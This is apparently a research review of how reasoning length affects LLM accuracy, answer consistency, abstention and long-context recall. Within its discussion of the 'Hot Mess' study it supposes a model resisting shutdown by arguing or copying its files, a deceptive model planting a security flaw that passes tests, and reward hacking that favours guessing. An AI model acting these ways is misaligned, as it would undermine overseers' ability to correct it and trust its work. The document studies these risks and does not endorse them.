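Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, argue that each task has a best number of reasoning steps. If a model uses too few, each step is too hard, and if it uses too many, there are more places to make a mistake. In their theory, accuracy with N steps is

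A(N) = α[(1 − E)(1 − σ)]^N

Here σ is the chance of setting up a step wrongly, E is the chance of getting its result wrong, and α is a constant. In the simplest version, E = T/(NM), where T is the number of operations in the task, N is the number of steps, and M is the number of operations the model can manage in one step. More steps make each one easier, so E falls, but σ applies at every step. If T/M is 0.8, σ is 2% and α is 1, accuracy is 20% with one step, 38% with four and 23% with 32.

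The researchers tested this by training small GPT-2 models to add long lists of numbers in steps of a chosen size. For problems with 24 additions, accuracy was 96% with 5 steps, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. This controlled comparison shows that splitting a task too finely can lower accuracy. The best number of steps rose with task difficulty and fell with model size, as the theory predicts.

Their evidence from ordinary language models is weaker. On hard mathematics problems, the best number of steps fell from 14 for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights to 4 for one with 72 billion. Each figure comes from only 30 questions. The larger model was up to 40 points more accurate at its best length than at its longest, but the researchers chose the best length after seeing the scores, which inflates the gap.

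#### Answers that spread out

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, argue that further reasoning makes a model's answers more varied. They represent answers as points on a line. The model's answers form a bell curve with center μ and variance v, and the score for an answer follows another bell curve with center m and variance w. The expected score is

1/√(2π(v + w)) · exp(−(m − μ)² / (2(v + w)))

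If the model's typical answer is off target, more variety helps at first because some answers land near the target. The score peaks when v + w equals the squared distance between the two centers. Beyond that, too many answers land far from the target. On this account, the early improvement comes from luck, since the model's typical answer hasn't improved.

The researchers extended the reasoning by blocking the marker that ends it and inserting "Wait" each time the model tried to stop. They used three small models trained on R1's traces. On school mathematics problems, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. They also measured entropy, which is zero if the model always gives the same answer and rises as its answers become more varied. Entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the reasoning grew from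 385 to 6,136 tokens.

The rise in entropy fits the explanation, but it would fit nearly any other too. A model that is right 80% of the time mostly gives the same answer, so if it starts making different mistakes, its answers become more varied whatever the cause. The test also pushed the models up to 40 times past the point where they tried to stop, so it is weak evidence about reasoning of normal length.

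#### Attention that weakens

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, study tasks in which a model must track an exact state through many changes, such as the order of 16 objects as neighbors swap places. They propose that each step is riskier than the one before, because the model's attention becomes spread over a growing text. The error rate at step d is

ε(d) = ε₀ + γd/L

where ε₀ is the starting error rate, γ is the rate at which attention weakens, and L is the number of steps over which the model can still use its earlier results reliably. The chance of completing m steps without an error is then at most

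exp(−mε₀ − γm(m + 1)/(2L))

For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the researchers use ε₀ = 0.02, γ = 0.15 and L = 150. The formula then gives an accuracy of 78% for 10 steps and 34% for 30, which matches what they measured. This is not an independent test, because they fitted the formula to those scores. If the error rate stayed at 2%, accuracy at 30 steps would be 55%.

Attention is less well established as the cause. The researchers calculate that a model's total attention capacity far exceeds what the puzzles require, so they attribute the errors to a decline in what the model can retrieve at each step. The spreading of attention they measured explains only about 11% of the increase in errors, and they did not measure the process that would have to explain the rest. "Depth" in this study is the number of steps a puzzle requires, so accuracy falls because the puzzles get longer. This doesn't show that more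 reasoning on the same puzzle would reduce accuracy.

### Tests that separate the explanations

| Explanation | Effect of too much reasoning on the most common answer | Error rate of later steps | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulating errors | No reason to improve | Same as for earlier steps | Fewer, larger steps |
| Spreading answers | Stays about the same while single answers scatter | Not specified | Voting |
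| Weakening attention | No reason to improve | Higher than for earlier steps | Leaving exact steps to a program |

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) provides the most informative test, comparing models trained to reason at different lengths. The accuracy of single answers peaked at an intermediate length. But the share of problems on which a model's most common answer was right kept rising, even where the accuracy of single answers leveled off or fell. This supports the idea that answers become more varied as reasoning gets longer. It counts against accumulating errors as the main cause, because these would make the right answer steadily less likely. It also contradicts part of Ghosal and colleagues' account, since the most common answer did improve. The models were trained separately, so a single model given more time to reason might behave differently.

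Guo and colleagues found that an error rate rising with each step fits GPT-4o's results significantly better than a constant one. They also tried to rule out poorly chosen reasoning length as the cause of the errors. Encouraging twelve models to reason for longer raised accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.2 points, and telling them how many steps the puzzle required raised it by 3.6 to 6.9. Training one small model on solutions of ideal length added 0.9 points. Access to a program that solves the puzzles raised accuracy much more, from 17–42% to 76–94%.

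These results show that the length of the reasoning is not the main difficulty in these puzzles, but they are not a fair test of Wu and colleagues' theory. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they devised the rival account's predictions themselves. Each step in the puzzle is also a single swap, so a model has little room to take the larger steps that would be better under Wu and colleagues' theory.

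How the best reasoning length varies with difficulty and ability doesn't distinguish the explanations well. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) confirms that the best length rises with difficulty and falls with ability, but explains this as a balance between underfitting and overfitting. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) also derives a best length that falls with ability, and criticizes Wu and colleagues for relying on specific assumptions about how errors grow with difficulty.

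Some models may have no clear best answer length. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's answers to mathematics problems by length. DeepSeek R1's accuracy peaked at 93% among fairly short answers and fell to 44% in the longest tenth, whereas a Qwen3 reasoning model scored 84% in its longest tenth, a few points below its peak. R1's accuracy may have fallen because its longest answers were to harder problems, but the difference between the models suggests that the effect of length depends more on training than on any general law.

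None of the three formulas describes a model that has the right answer and then abandons it. In the addition and swapping tasks, the answer isn't available until the last step, so the model can't abandon it earlier. The failures that Caldarella and colleagues examined look more like a model doubting its answer without good reason, and nobody has yet offered a tested formula for that.

### Stopping earlier, or voting

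The simplest remedy is to stop once the answer seems settled. Caldarella and colleagues asked for an answer after each step and stopped when it had stayed the same several times in a row:

| Rule | Average steps | Accuracy | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early stop | 17.2 | 66.5% | 10.1% |
| Same answer 5 times | 8.9 | 64.3% | 18.4% |
| Same answer 2 times | 5.1 | 63.2% | 14.1% |

Stopping early greatly reduced the amount of text but slightly lowered accuracy, and more questions ended with a wrong answer after the model had earlier reached the right one. This can happen because an answer that stays the same for a few steps may still be wrong, so the rule sometimes stops a model before it corrects its mistake.

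Guan and colleagues calculated how well stopping rules could do if they chose perfectly. Deciding only whether to reason at all on each question gives about 73% accuracy, against 72.3% for always reasoning in full. Choosing the best reasoning limit for each question gives 76%, and choosing the best stopping point for each trace gives 81%. The last figure is the average measured peak, so it is too high for the reasons already given. The possible savings are more impressive, since the best limit for each question would let the models match the accuracy of full reasoning with 35% of the tokens. The researchers also adapted three published methods, including one that stops when the model is nearly ready to end its reasoning. All three fell short of the ideal, which depends on knowing the right answers.

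Training a model to stop at the right time works slightly better. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) look for places where a model states an answer during its reasoning, then reward the text leading up to a right answer and penalize the text leading from there to a wrong one. This raised the average accuracy of a model with 4 billion weights on four mathematics benchmarks from 55.65% to 59.45%, compared with 58.13% after the same training without this feature. On AIME 2025, however, the model did 2.8 points worse than with the ordinary training. Simply rewarding short right answers gave 56.88%, which suggests that the model has to learn which second thoughts to drop rather than just to be brief.

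Another option is majority voting, which uses the same number of tokens to generate several separate traces and takes the most common answer. In Ghosal and colleagues' test on school mathematics with 16,000 tokens, this raised the smallest model's accuracy by 10.1 points over a single normal trace, while extending one trace with "Wait" lowered it by 11.8 points. The 22-point gap overstates the benefit of majority voting, because inserting "Wait" dozens of times is a poor way to use tokens, but the 10-point gain over normal reasoning is still large.

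Short traces are a natural choice when voting over several answers. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) sampled several answers to each question. On mathematics benchmarks, the answer with the shortest trace was right more often than a randomly chosen one, by an average of 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points depending on the model. The trace lengths varied naturally, so this doesn't show that forcing a model to write shorter traces would help.

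Voting can't help where the most common answer is wrong. The finding that the most common answer keeps improving with length suggests that long traces may be better to vote on than short ones when the number of tokens isn't limited. With a fixed number of tokens, a developer must choose between a few long traces, whose most common answer is more often right, and many short ones, which make it easier to tell which answer is the most common.

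## Errors that become less consistent as reasoning and actions lengthen

Voting over several answers corrects mistakes that differ from run to run, but not a mistake that a model makes every time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) found that errors were less consistent in runs where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. They take this as evidence that future AI failures will look more like accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. However, most models became slightly more consistent when the researchers asked for more reasoning, and inconsistent errors are weak evidence about a model's goals.

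### Bias and variance

The study divides a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures the mistakes a model makes consistently, and variance measures how much its results differ between attempts. Suppose two models each make 30 attempts at the same coding task, and 20 automatic tests check each attempt. Model A passes 15 of the tests every time, but passes each of the other five in only 6 attempts. Model B passes each of the 20 tests in 24 attempts, and fails different tests on different attempts. Both models pass an average of 16 tests per attempt.

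If a model passes a test with frequency p, its squared bias on that test is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). These add up to 1 − p, the failure rate. Averaging over the 20 tests gives:

| Model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 20% |
| B | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |

The study's main measure is the variance share, which the researchers call "error-incoherence". It describes the pattern of a model's failures, not their number. If Model B improved until it passed each test 90% of the time, its error would halve to 0.10, but its variance share would rise to 90%.

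For multiple-choice questions, the study uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

error = D(y ‖ f̄) + average of D(f̄ ‖ f)

Here D is the KL divergence, y is the correct answer, f is the set of probabilities the model gives the options in one run, and f̄ is a type of average of f over all runs. The first term corresponds to squared bias and the second is the variance. A version based on squared differences gave similar trends.

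### Thirty attempts at each question

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, and collected at least 30 answers to each question. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they drew three answers with each of ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. The variance therefore includes both a model's sensitivity to the examples and the randomness of its output. In the main analysis, Sonnet 4 and the OpenAI models could express doubt because they gave a probability for each option instead of picking one.

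For software, the study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems with automatic tests. Each model attempted each problem 30 times, working as an agent that could run commands and see the results.

The safety questions resembled the ones about being shut down in Gema and colleagues' study. For an open-ended version, the researchers removed the answer options, which left no fixed target for calculating bias. They instead converted each answer into a list of numbers, using a program that gives similar texts similar numbers, and measured how widely a model's answers were spread.

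### Questions that lead to longer reasoning

In their first analysis, Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by the average length of a model's reasoning, or by its average number of actions on SWE-bench, and divided them into equal groups. The variance share was higher in the groups with longer runs. On SWE-bench it rose most steeply for o3-mini, which started lowest. Answers to the open-ended safety questions also generally varied more where the models reasoned for longer. In one example, chosen for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched on almost every attempt between two opposite answers about being disconnected.

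The multiple-choice safety results are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers show only the sets of questions with noticeable trends.

Difficulty may explain much of the pattern, since accuracy was also lower on questions with longer reasoning. But more mistakes don't, by definition, mean that variance makes up a larger share of error. If a coding test becomes harder and a model's pass rate falls from 80% to 20%, the share of its error due to variance also falls from 80% to 20%. This counters one reader's online argument that the result is trivial because harder tasks lead to more mistakes and therefore more variance. On GPQA, both bias and variance were higher on questions with longer reasoning, but variance increased faster. Perhaps the models partly understood these questions and so varied between several answers, while their errors on easy questions came more often from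 fixed misconceptions.

### Longer and shorter attempts at the same question

To separate length from difficulty, the researchers split the attempts at each question at the median length. The variance share was much higher in the longer half on both GPQA and SWE-bench, while accuracy was similar in the two halves.

The longer half of the attempts was about as accurate as the shorter half. If total error was also about the same, the longer half's higher variance must have been offset by lower bias. In that case, the longer attempts were no worse overall, but their failures were less repetitive. This makes it harder to predict which tasks a model will fail, but makes voting across several attempts more effective.

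The lengths still varied naturally, so a bad start could explain both the length and the inconsistency. Some questions may also have wrong answers that seem plausible only after a long argument, so longer attempts would reach a wider range of answers. On SWE-bench, the scoring may also contribute, because the researchers stopped any attempt that reached 250 messages or an hour and scored it as if the model had changed nothing. The longer half may therefore mix finished work with attempts that failed only because they reached a limit.

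In a separate experiment, researchers trained very small models, with 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. The variance share rose with the number of steps, as we would expect if small errors add up and nothing corrects them. But these models always produced the same output from the same starting point, so the variance came from comparing 4,096 starting points. The result doesn't directly apply to repeated attempts at the same task.

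### Asking for more reasoning

The researchers also varied how much reasoning they requested on GPQA, from 1,024 to about 16,000 tokens for Sonnet 4 and from low to high effort for OpenAI's models. Larger budgets raised accuracy and slightly lowered the variance share for every model except Sonnet 4. This decrease was much smaller than the increase in variance share from naturally short to naturally long attempts.

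These results make it unlikely that longer reasoning generally causes inconsistency, at least within normal settings. Ghosal and colleagues got their more varied answers by forcing reasoning far beyond its normal length.

Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger budgets help because they let a model correct its errors, but their own check gave this idea little support. They counted how often Qwen3 used the word "Wait" in its reasoning, as a rough sign of self-correction. On GPQA, the count had no clear relation to the variance share. On a set of general-knowledge questions, more frequent use was associated with less consistent errors.

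Combining answers worked more reliably. The researchers drew 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged its probabilities over groups of up to 32 answers. As statistical theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. An agent often can't use this method because it can't undo an action and try again.

### From inconsistent errors to accidents

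The study grew out of an essay by one of its researchers, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who contrasted an AI system that consistently pursues the wrong goal with one that pursues no consistent goal. He pointed out that humans are intelligent and often behave like "a hot mess", whereas fears about superintelligent AI usually involve a system with a consistent goal. Hägele and colleagues connect the wrong goal with bias and the lack of a consistent goal with variance. Because variance made up a larger share of the error on longer tasks, they expect failures on future, more demanding tasks to resemble industrial accidents. In a blog post about the study, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown.

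The researchers make an exception for goals that developers specify badly. A model may learn to pursue such a goal competently, and its failures would then be consistent. The researchers therefore recommend paying relatively more attention to reward hacking, where a model earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. They believe the tasks in their study had no serious problem of this type. The study therefore leaves out the source of consistent failure that worries them most, and we can't use its results to estimate how often that source will cause future failures.

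RobertM (2026), in the LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, accepted that the variance share rises with task length but objected to the conclusions. RobertM complained that "incoherence" has a technical meaning in the study but suggests confused behavior to most readers. One of the study's researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. Sohl-Dickstein called parts of the original blog post "sloppy" and apologized, but defended the paper. The revised blog post calls the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures instead of simply evidence.

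The new name is more accurate because the study compares separate attempts and doesn't measure whether a model contradicts itself within one. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) did measure this, in agents that had to explain a choice between waiting and eating. Among agents that failed the task, 0.43% of those that used words such as "because", "if" and "but" least densely in their explanations argued for both choices, compared with 1.89% of those that used them most densely. The correlation was only 0.04, and it may partly result from the measure itself, since arguing for both choices tends to involve words like "but".

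### Does an inconsistent error rule out a consistent goal?

RobertM argued that a high variance share isn't reassuring, using the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error would be variance, but RobertM saw no reason why that should mean it has no harmful goal. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would still be "a much better position to be in", because any wrong goal would be less consistent across runs and over time. The model in this example is good because its bias is tiny, and a high variance share doesn't guarantee that. A model with a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09 has the same 90% variance share as one with 0.05 and 0.45, yet the second makes five times as much consistent error. To judge the danger of consistent failures, we need to know the amount of bias as well as its share.

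Bias can also come from a lack of ability rather than a wrong goal. RobertM distinguished between what a model is unable to do and what it is inclined to do. A model that misunderstands a physics concept may give the same wrong answer on all 30 attempts while trying to answer correctly. The study would count this as bias, just as it would if the model gave that answer deliberately.

Conversely, a consistent goal can produce varied actions. Another commenter on RobertM's post noted that the best strategy in many games is partly random. A good rock-paper-scissors player makes unpredictable moves but always wants to win. A model trying to avoid being shut down might argue with its user in one run and copy its files in another. Its actions would then show high variance, even if it avoided shutdown every time. The open-ended safety test in the study compares the wording of answers, so it can't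 distinguish a change of goal from a different way of expressing the same one.

RobertM also argued that the study overlooks models that deceive their testers. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a model would show up as bias, because it would consistently cause an outcome people don't want. This is true if the test measures that outcome. But a deceptive model could do its best on science questions, so its remaining errors would be unintended. It could also hide a security flaw in code that passed every SWE-bench test.

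David Johnston gave the best defense of the inference in a comment on RobertM's post. A common fear in AI safety is that models will become competent at pursuing goals before they reliably learn the right ones. Their failures would then usually be consistent, because a competent system has little reason to act at random. Mostly inconsistent failures should therefore make this scenario seem a little less likely. Johnston considers this "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable systems. That seems right, because science questions and programming problems give a model little opportunity to pursue a wrong goal, so we would expect few failures of that type on these tasks even if the fear were justified.

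*The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes*, another LessWrong post, proposes experiments that could reveal why long runs fail. An agent might lose track of an earlier instruction, fail to look for needed information, or have values that lead it to act badly even when it understands the situation. Researchers could repeat the instruction just before the decision, or prompt the agent to gather more information, and see which failures disappear. The post predicts that lost instructions cause most of the inconsistency in long runs, but it reports no data. Researchers could test the accident prediction more directly by training a model to pursue a known wrong goal and measuring how consistently it achieves that goal on tasks of different lengths.

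## More reasoning on questions the model cannot answer

Most questions in the tests so far have a right answer, but many real questions don't. If someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram and leaves out the dog's weight, a good response asks for the weight. This is a form of abstention, which means declining to answer because the question has no answer or the model doesn't know it. Reasoning models often abstain less than the ordinary models they started from. Testing whether more reasoning makes a model less willing to abstain requires giving one model the same questions at several reasoning budgets, and the evidence for an effect in those tests is much weaker.

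### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should decline to answer. Some of these questions lack necessary information or rest on a false premise, while others concern matters of opinion, recent events or things nobody knows. For three of the sets, the researchers took mathematics and science problems and deleted everything before the final question.

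Their main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains. A model that abstained on every question would have perfect recall, so they also checked whether abstentions were appropriate, and they usually were. Another language model judged the responses, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample.

The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. One was Llama 3.3 70B, which DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning traces, and the other was s1.1, based on Qwen 2.5. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they were also worse at abstaining in mathematics, the subject their training emphasized. They often expressed uncertainty in their traces and then gave a definite final answer.

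Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found a similar pattern in a larger sample of six model pairs. They warned every model that information might be missing. The ordinary models were better at abstaining than at answering, mainly because of four of the six pairs, while the reasoning models were worse at abstaining. The reasoning models also wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, although the first quarter of a reasoning trace was typically enough to identify what was missing. In a small study, 83 people took about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

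Results on invented words are harder to interpret. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) recombined parts of real names and technical terms into more than 60,000 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry". Jung and Gonen discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, so anything a model states about the rest is almost certainly made up. When asked what the terms meant, a DeepSeek reasoning model invented a meaning 67% of the time, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did so 55% of the time at low reasoning effort. Five of the six ordinary models in the main test ranged from 9% to 55%, but Google's Gemma 3 reached 87%. Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models invent more. However, most of these models have different origins, and the ordinary ones differ from each other more than they differ from the reasoning models.

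### One model at several budgets

Kirichenko and colleagues also cut off s1.1's reasoning at lengths from 512 to 4,096 tokens and made it answer. With more reasoning, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its abstention didn't improve on one set of altered arithmetic problems and got worse on another. The DeepSeek model showed the same trend, but OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when the researchers changed its effort setting. This is good evidence of harm in two models from early 2025, at fairly short reasoning lengths.

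A model can also abstain because it doesn't know a fact. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, gave factual questions to 14 reasoning models without access to the web. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise say "I don't know". The share of questions a model gets wrong is then

wrong answers = (share of questions attempted) × (share of attempts that are wrong)

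More reasoning rarely produced a steady rise in accuracy, but it often changed how many questions a model attempted. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, raising reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of wrong answers by 25 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b, 12 for o3-mini and 9 for GPT-5. For gpt-oss-20b, 95.0% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined at low effort. For xAI's Grok-3 mini, the share of wrong answers fell by 4.4 points. Of the questions it stopped getting wrong, it declined to answer 93.1% and answered only 6.9% correctly.

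Some of the abstentions at low budgets were accidental. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash often used up its 256-token budget before it finished reasoning, then answered "I don't know". A larger budget let it finish and give a specific answer, which was sometimes wrong.

Turning on reasoning often had a different effect from adding more of it. The table shows each model's SimpleQA results with little or no reasoning and with a small amount.

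| Model | Right answers, off → on | Wrong answers, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% |

Wrong answers fell in four of the six models. For GPT-5, a little reasoning reduced them by 9.6 points, but going from low to high effort raised them by about as much. A test at only two settings would miss this reversal.

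Jung and Gonen found that gpt-oss-20b fabricated answers less often at medium reasoning effort than at low. The rate fell from 55% to 41% when they asked what a made-up term meant, and from 73% to 44% when they asked where it came from. But these rates count only finished answers, and at medium effort the model often reached the length limit before answering. It answered only 25% of the "where" questions, so the rate across all of them could be anywhere from 11% to 86%, depending on how it would have answered the rest.

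The result for meanings is more secure, because the model finished 80% of those answers. Even if every unfinished answer had been an invention, the invention rate would be 52.5%, slightly below the 54.7% at low effort. None of the other seven combinations of question and name type would still show an improvement in this worst case.

With more reasoning, the same model therefore gave more wrong answers about real facts but probably fewer about invented terms. This may be partly because Zhao and colleagues invited the model to say "I don't know", which made it cautious from the start, while Jung and Gonen only asked their question. An invented term may also look more suspicious on closer examination, whereas a question about a real person contains no similar clue that the model lacks the answer.

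### Why guessing pays

Zhao and colleagues connect their results to an argument by Adam Kalai and colleagues that training and testing both encourage models to guess. Suppose a grader pays 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of guessing correctly, its expected scores are

guess: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

"I don't know": 0

Guessing has a higher expected score than not answering whenever p is above zero. A model that has no idea of someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it. Over 1,000 such questions, it would score about 3 points by guessing and none by admitting it didn't know, with no penalty for the roughly 997 false birthdays. If a wrong answer subtracted 1 point, a guess would have an expected score of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more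 than 50% sure. With a penalty of 3 points, it would have to be more than 75% sure.

A common training method, GRPO, turns these scores into changes in behavior. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and the method makes each answer more or less likely according to

A = (r − μ)/σ

where r is the answer's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose a model answers "I don't know" 15 times and makes one lucky guess. The guess gets a value of about +3.9 and each honest answer about −0.26, so training makes guessing more likely. This resembles reward hacking, since a guess earns the reward without the knowledge it should encourage.

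However, if a question has no right answer, all 16 responses earn 0, so the method doesn't favor any of them. The incentive to answer therefore comes from questions that do have answers, and the tendency to answer must carry over to those that don't.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a family of models with published checkpoints from each stage of training, and found that abstention fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct responses. But on questions with missing context, it had already fallen sharply in an earlier stage, when the model learned by imitating example responses. The two reasoning models in their main comparison also learned by imitation, so rewards could have affected them only through the models they copied. Rewards probably contribute to the problem, but examples that always end in a definite answer could also teach models not to abstain.

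Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four small reasoning models with a different reward. It takes account of whether the final response is appropriate, and penalizes reasoning that continues after the model has determined whether information is missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average and traces became 44% shorter, while the models could still answer ordinary questions. This shows that training can restore abstention, but not that shorter reasoning was responsible, because the reward also encouraged appropriate abstention.

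### Recalling a fact or inventing one

The incentive to guess explains differences between models better than differences between reasoning budgets, because a model's weights are the same at every budget. The effect of extra reasoning on a factual answer seems to depend on whether the model has stored the fact.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that reasoning helps models retrieve facts even when the question requires no step-by-step work. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning trace with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a checked version of SimpleQA rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%, so some of the benefit comes from extra computation alone. The benefit grew as the filler lengthened to about 2,048 tokens, then declined.

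Real reasoning traces helped more, because the model recalled related facts that led it to the answer. When the researchers gave it a short list of those facts and switched reasoning off, the model kept most of the improvement. But if a trace contained an invented fact, the final answer was more likely to be wrong.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys* (2026) tested facts that models couldn't recall directly. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of those the models had stored, but at most a fifth of those they hadn't. Zhao and colleagues express the limit as an inequality:

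I(A; R) ≤ I(A; M)

However long a trained model reasons, its response can't contain more information about an arbitrary fact than the model already had. A search tool removes this limit. On a set of difficult research questions, more reasoning with search raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, more reasoning left accuracy unchanged and increased wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

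The inequality limits accuracy but doesn't explain why a model stops abstaining. A longer trace may let the model build a plausible story. When asked about an award, gpt-oss-20b abstained at low reasoning effort. At high effort, it went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of 2005 without finding new evidence, and it answered incorrectly.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, looked for this pattern in questions about internet standards. Reasoning traces that led to invented answers averaged 1,409 tokens, compared with 1,029 for right answers, and the model reconsidered earlier claims about twice as often in them. The researchers did not control trace length, so harder questions may explain both the longer traces and the invented answers. When the question contained false statements, traces in which the model rejected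 them were slightly longer (1,254 tokens) than those in which it accepted them (1,173 tokens). Reconsidering a claim can evidently expose an error as well as reinforce one.

A controlled test gives the idea some support. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated worlds in which a program determines the correct answer to every question. In a world of rooms, doors and movable objects, turning on reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.6's error rate on questions about what it could directly observe from 3.7% to 1.7%. But its error rate on questions about causes, such as which paths a flood would block, rose from 20.1% to 25.2%. The researchers suggest that predicting consequences gives a model more opportunity to invent intermediate events.

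But in their other two settings, reasoning slightly reduced Opus 4.6's errors about the consequences of chess moves and made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more accurate about causes in records of computer commands. The causal questions also have definite answers, so the increase in errors is weak evidence about abstention. Opus 4.6's error rate was 3.4% with and without reasoning on the simulated-room questions that tested whether it recognized a lack of evidence.

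### Abstention in newer models

Liu and colleagues also varied reasoning effort on questions about whether a record of computer commands contained enough evidence for a conclusion. The table shows the share of correct responses.

| Model | None | Low | Medium | High | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.7% | 64.4% | 63.5% | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 77.9% | 76.9% | 84.3% | 78.6% |

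They take GPT-5.5's results as a sign that reasoning interferes with abstention, since three of the four reasoning settings scored below no reasoning. But the test had only about 105 questions, so the drop from 80.8% to 76.9% is a difference of four answers. GPT-5.5 also scored highest at high effort, and Sonnet 4.6 scored higher at every reasoning setting than without reasoning.

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 mini to fix bugs that didn't exist. The model correctly left the code alone 61.5% of the time at low reasoning effort and 65.8% at the highest setting, a difference within the margin of error of about 7 points. Changing the instructions made a larger difference. Kirichenko and colleagues likewise found that a prompt describing when to abstain helped both reasoning and ordinary models do so, without making them much more likely to refuse answerable questions.

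The evidence that reasoning training reduces abstention is therefore much stronger than the evidence that larger reasoning budgets do. Reasoning training reduced abstention in most of the matched pairs, though these were all open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters. A larger budget made several 2025 models attempt more factual questions they couldn't answer, but had no consistent effect on abstention in GPT-5.5, Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 mini. These newer models may still abstain less than they would have without reasoning training. Outside researchers can't check this by switching reasoning off, because that doesn't undo the training.

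## Finding facts and tracking changes in long inputs

Models often use their input less well as it grows, a decline that researchers call context rot. By late 2026, leading models could nearly always find a single stated fact in 512,000 tokens, but they still got worse at tracking a long series of changes as the input grew. Researchers disagree about whether the cause is length itself or added text that competes with the facts the model needs.

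### From "Lost in the Middle" to "context rot"

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia, exactly one of which contained the answer, and varied the position of that passage. Models did best when it came first or last and worst when it was in the middle. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo got 56.1% of the questions right with no passages and 88.3% with only the correct one. With 20 or 30 passages, its lowest score was below what it got with none.

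Later tests gave different results on the effect of position. In *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, models favored text near the end, and on long inputs they often did better with a fact in the middle than at the start. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), which named the decline, tested 18 models with a sentence placed at 11 positions in inputs of eight lengths and found no notable effect of position.

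Chroma sells retrieval software, which selects relevant passages so that a model doesn't have to read everything. Troynikov and Huber, who wrote the report with Hong, cofounded the company. Chroma therefore benefits if people believe that models are unreliable on long inputs, but it published its code, so others can check the results.

In one test, Chroma hid a sentence about a college classmate's writing advice in a collection of essays and asked models what the advice was. Models did worse as the input grew, and their accuracy fell faster when the question and the hidden sentence were worded less similarly. Adding one misleading sentence, such as one about a college professor's writing advice, lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further. All the models did better when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text.

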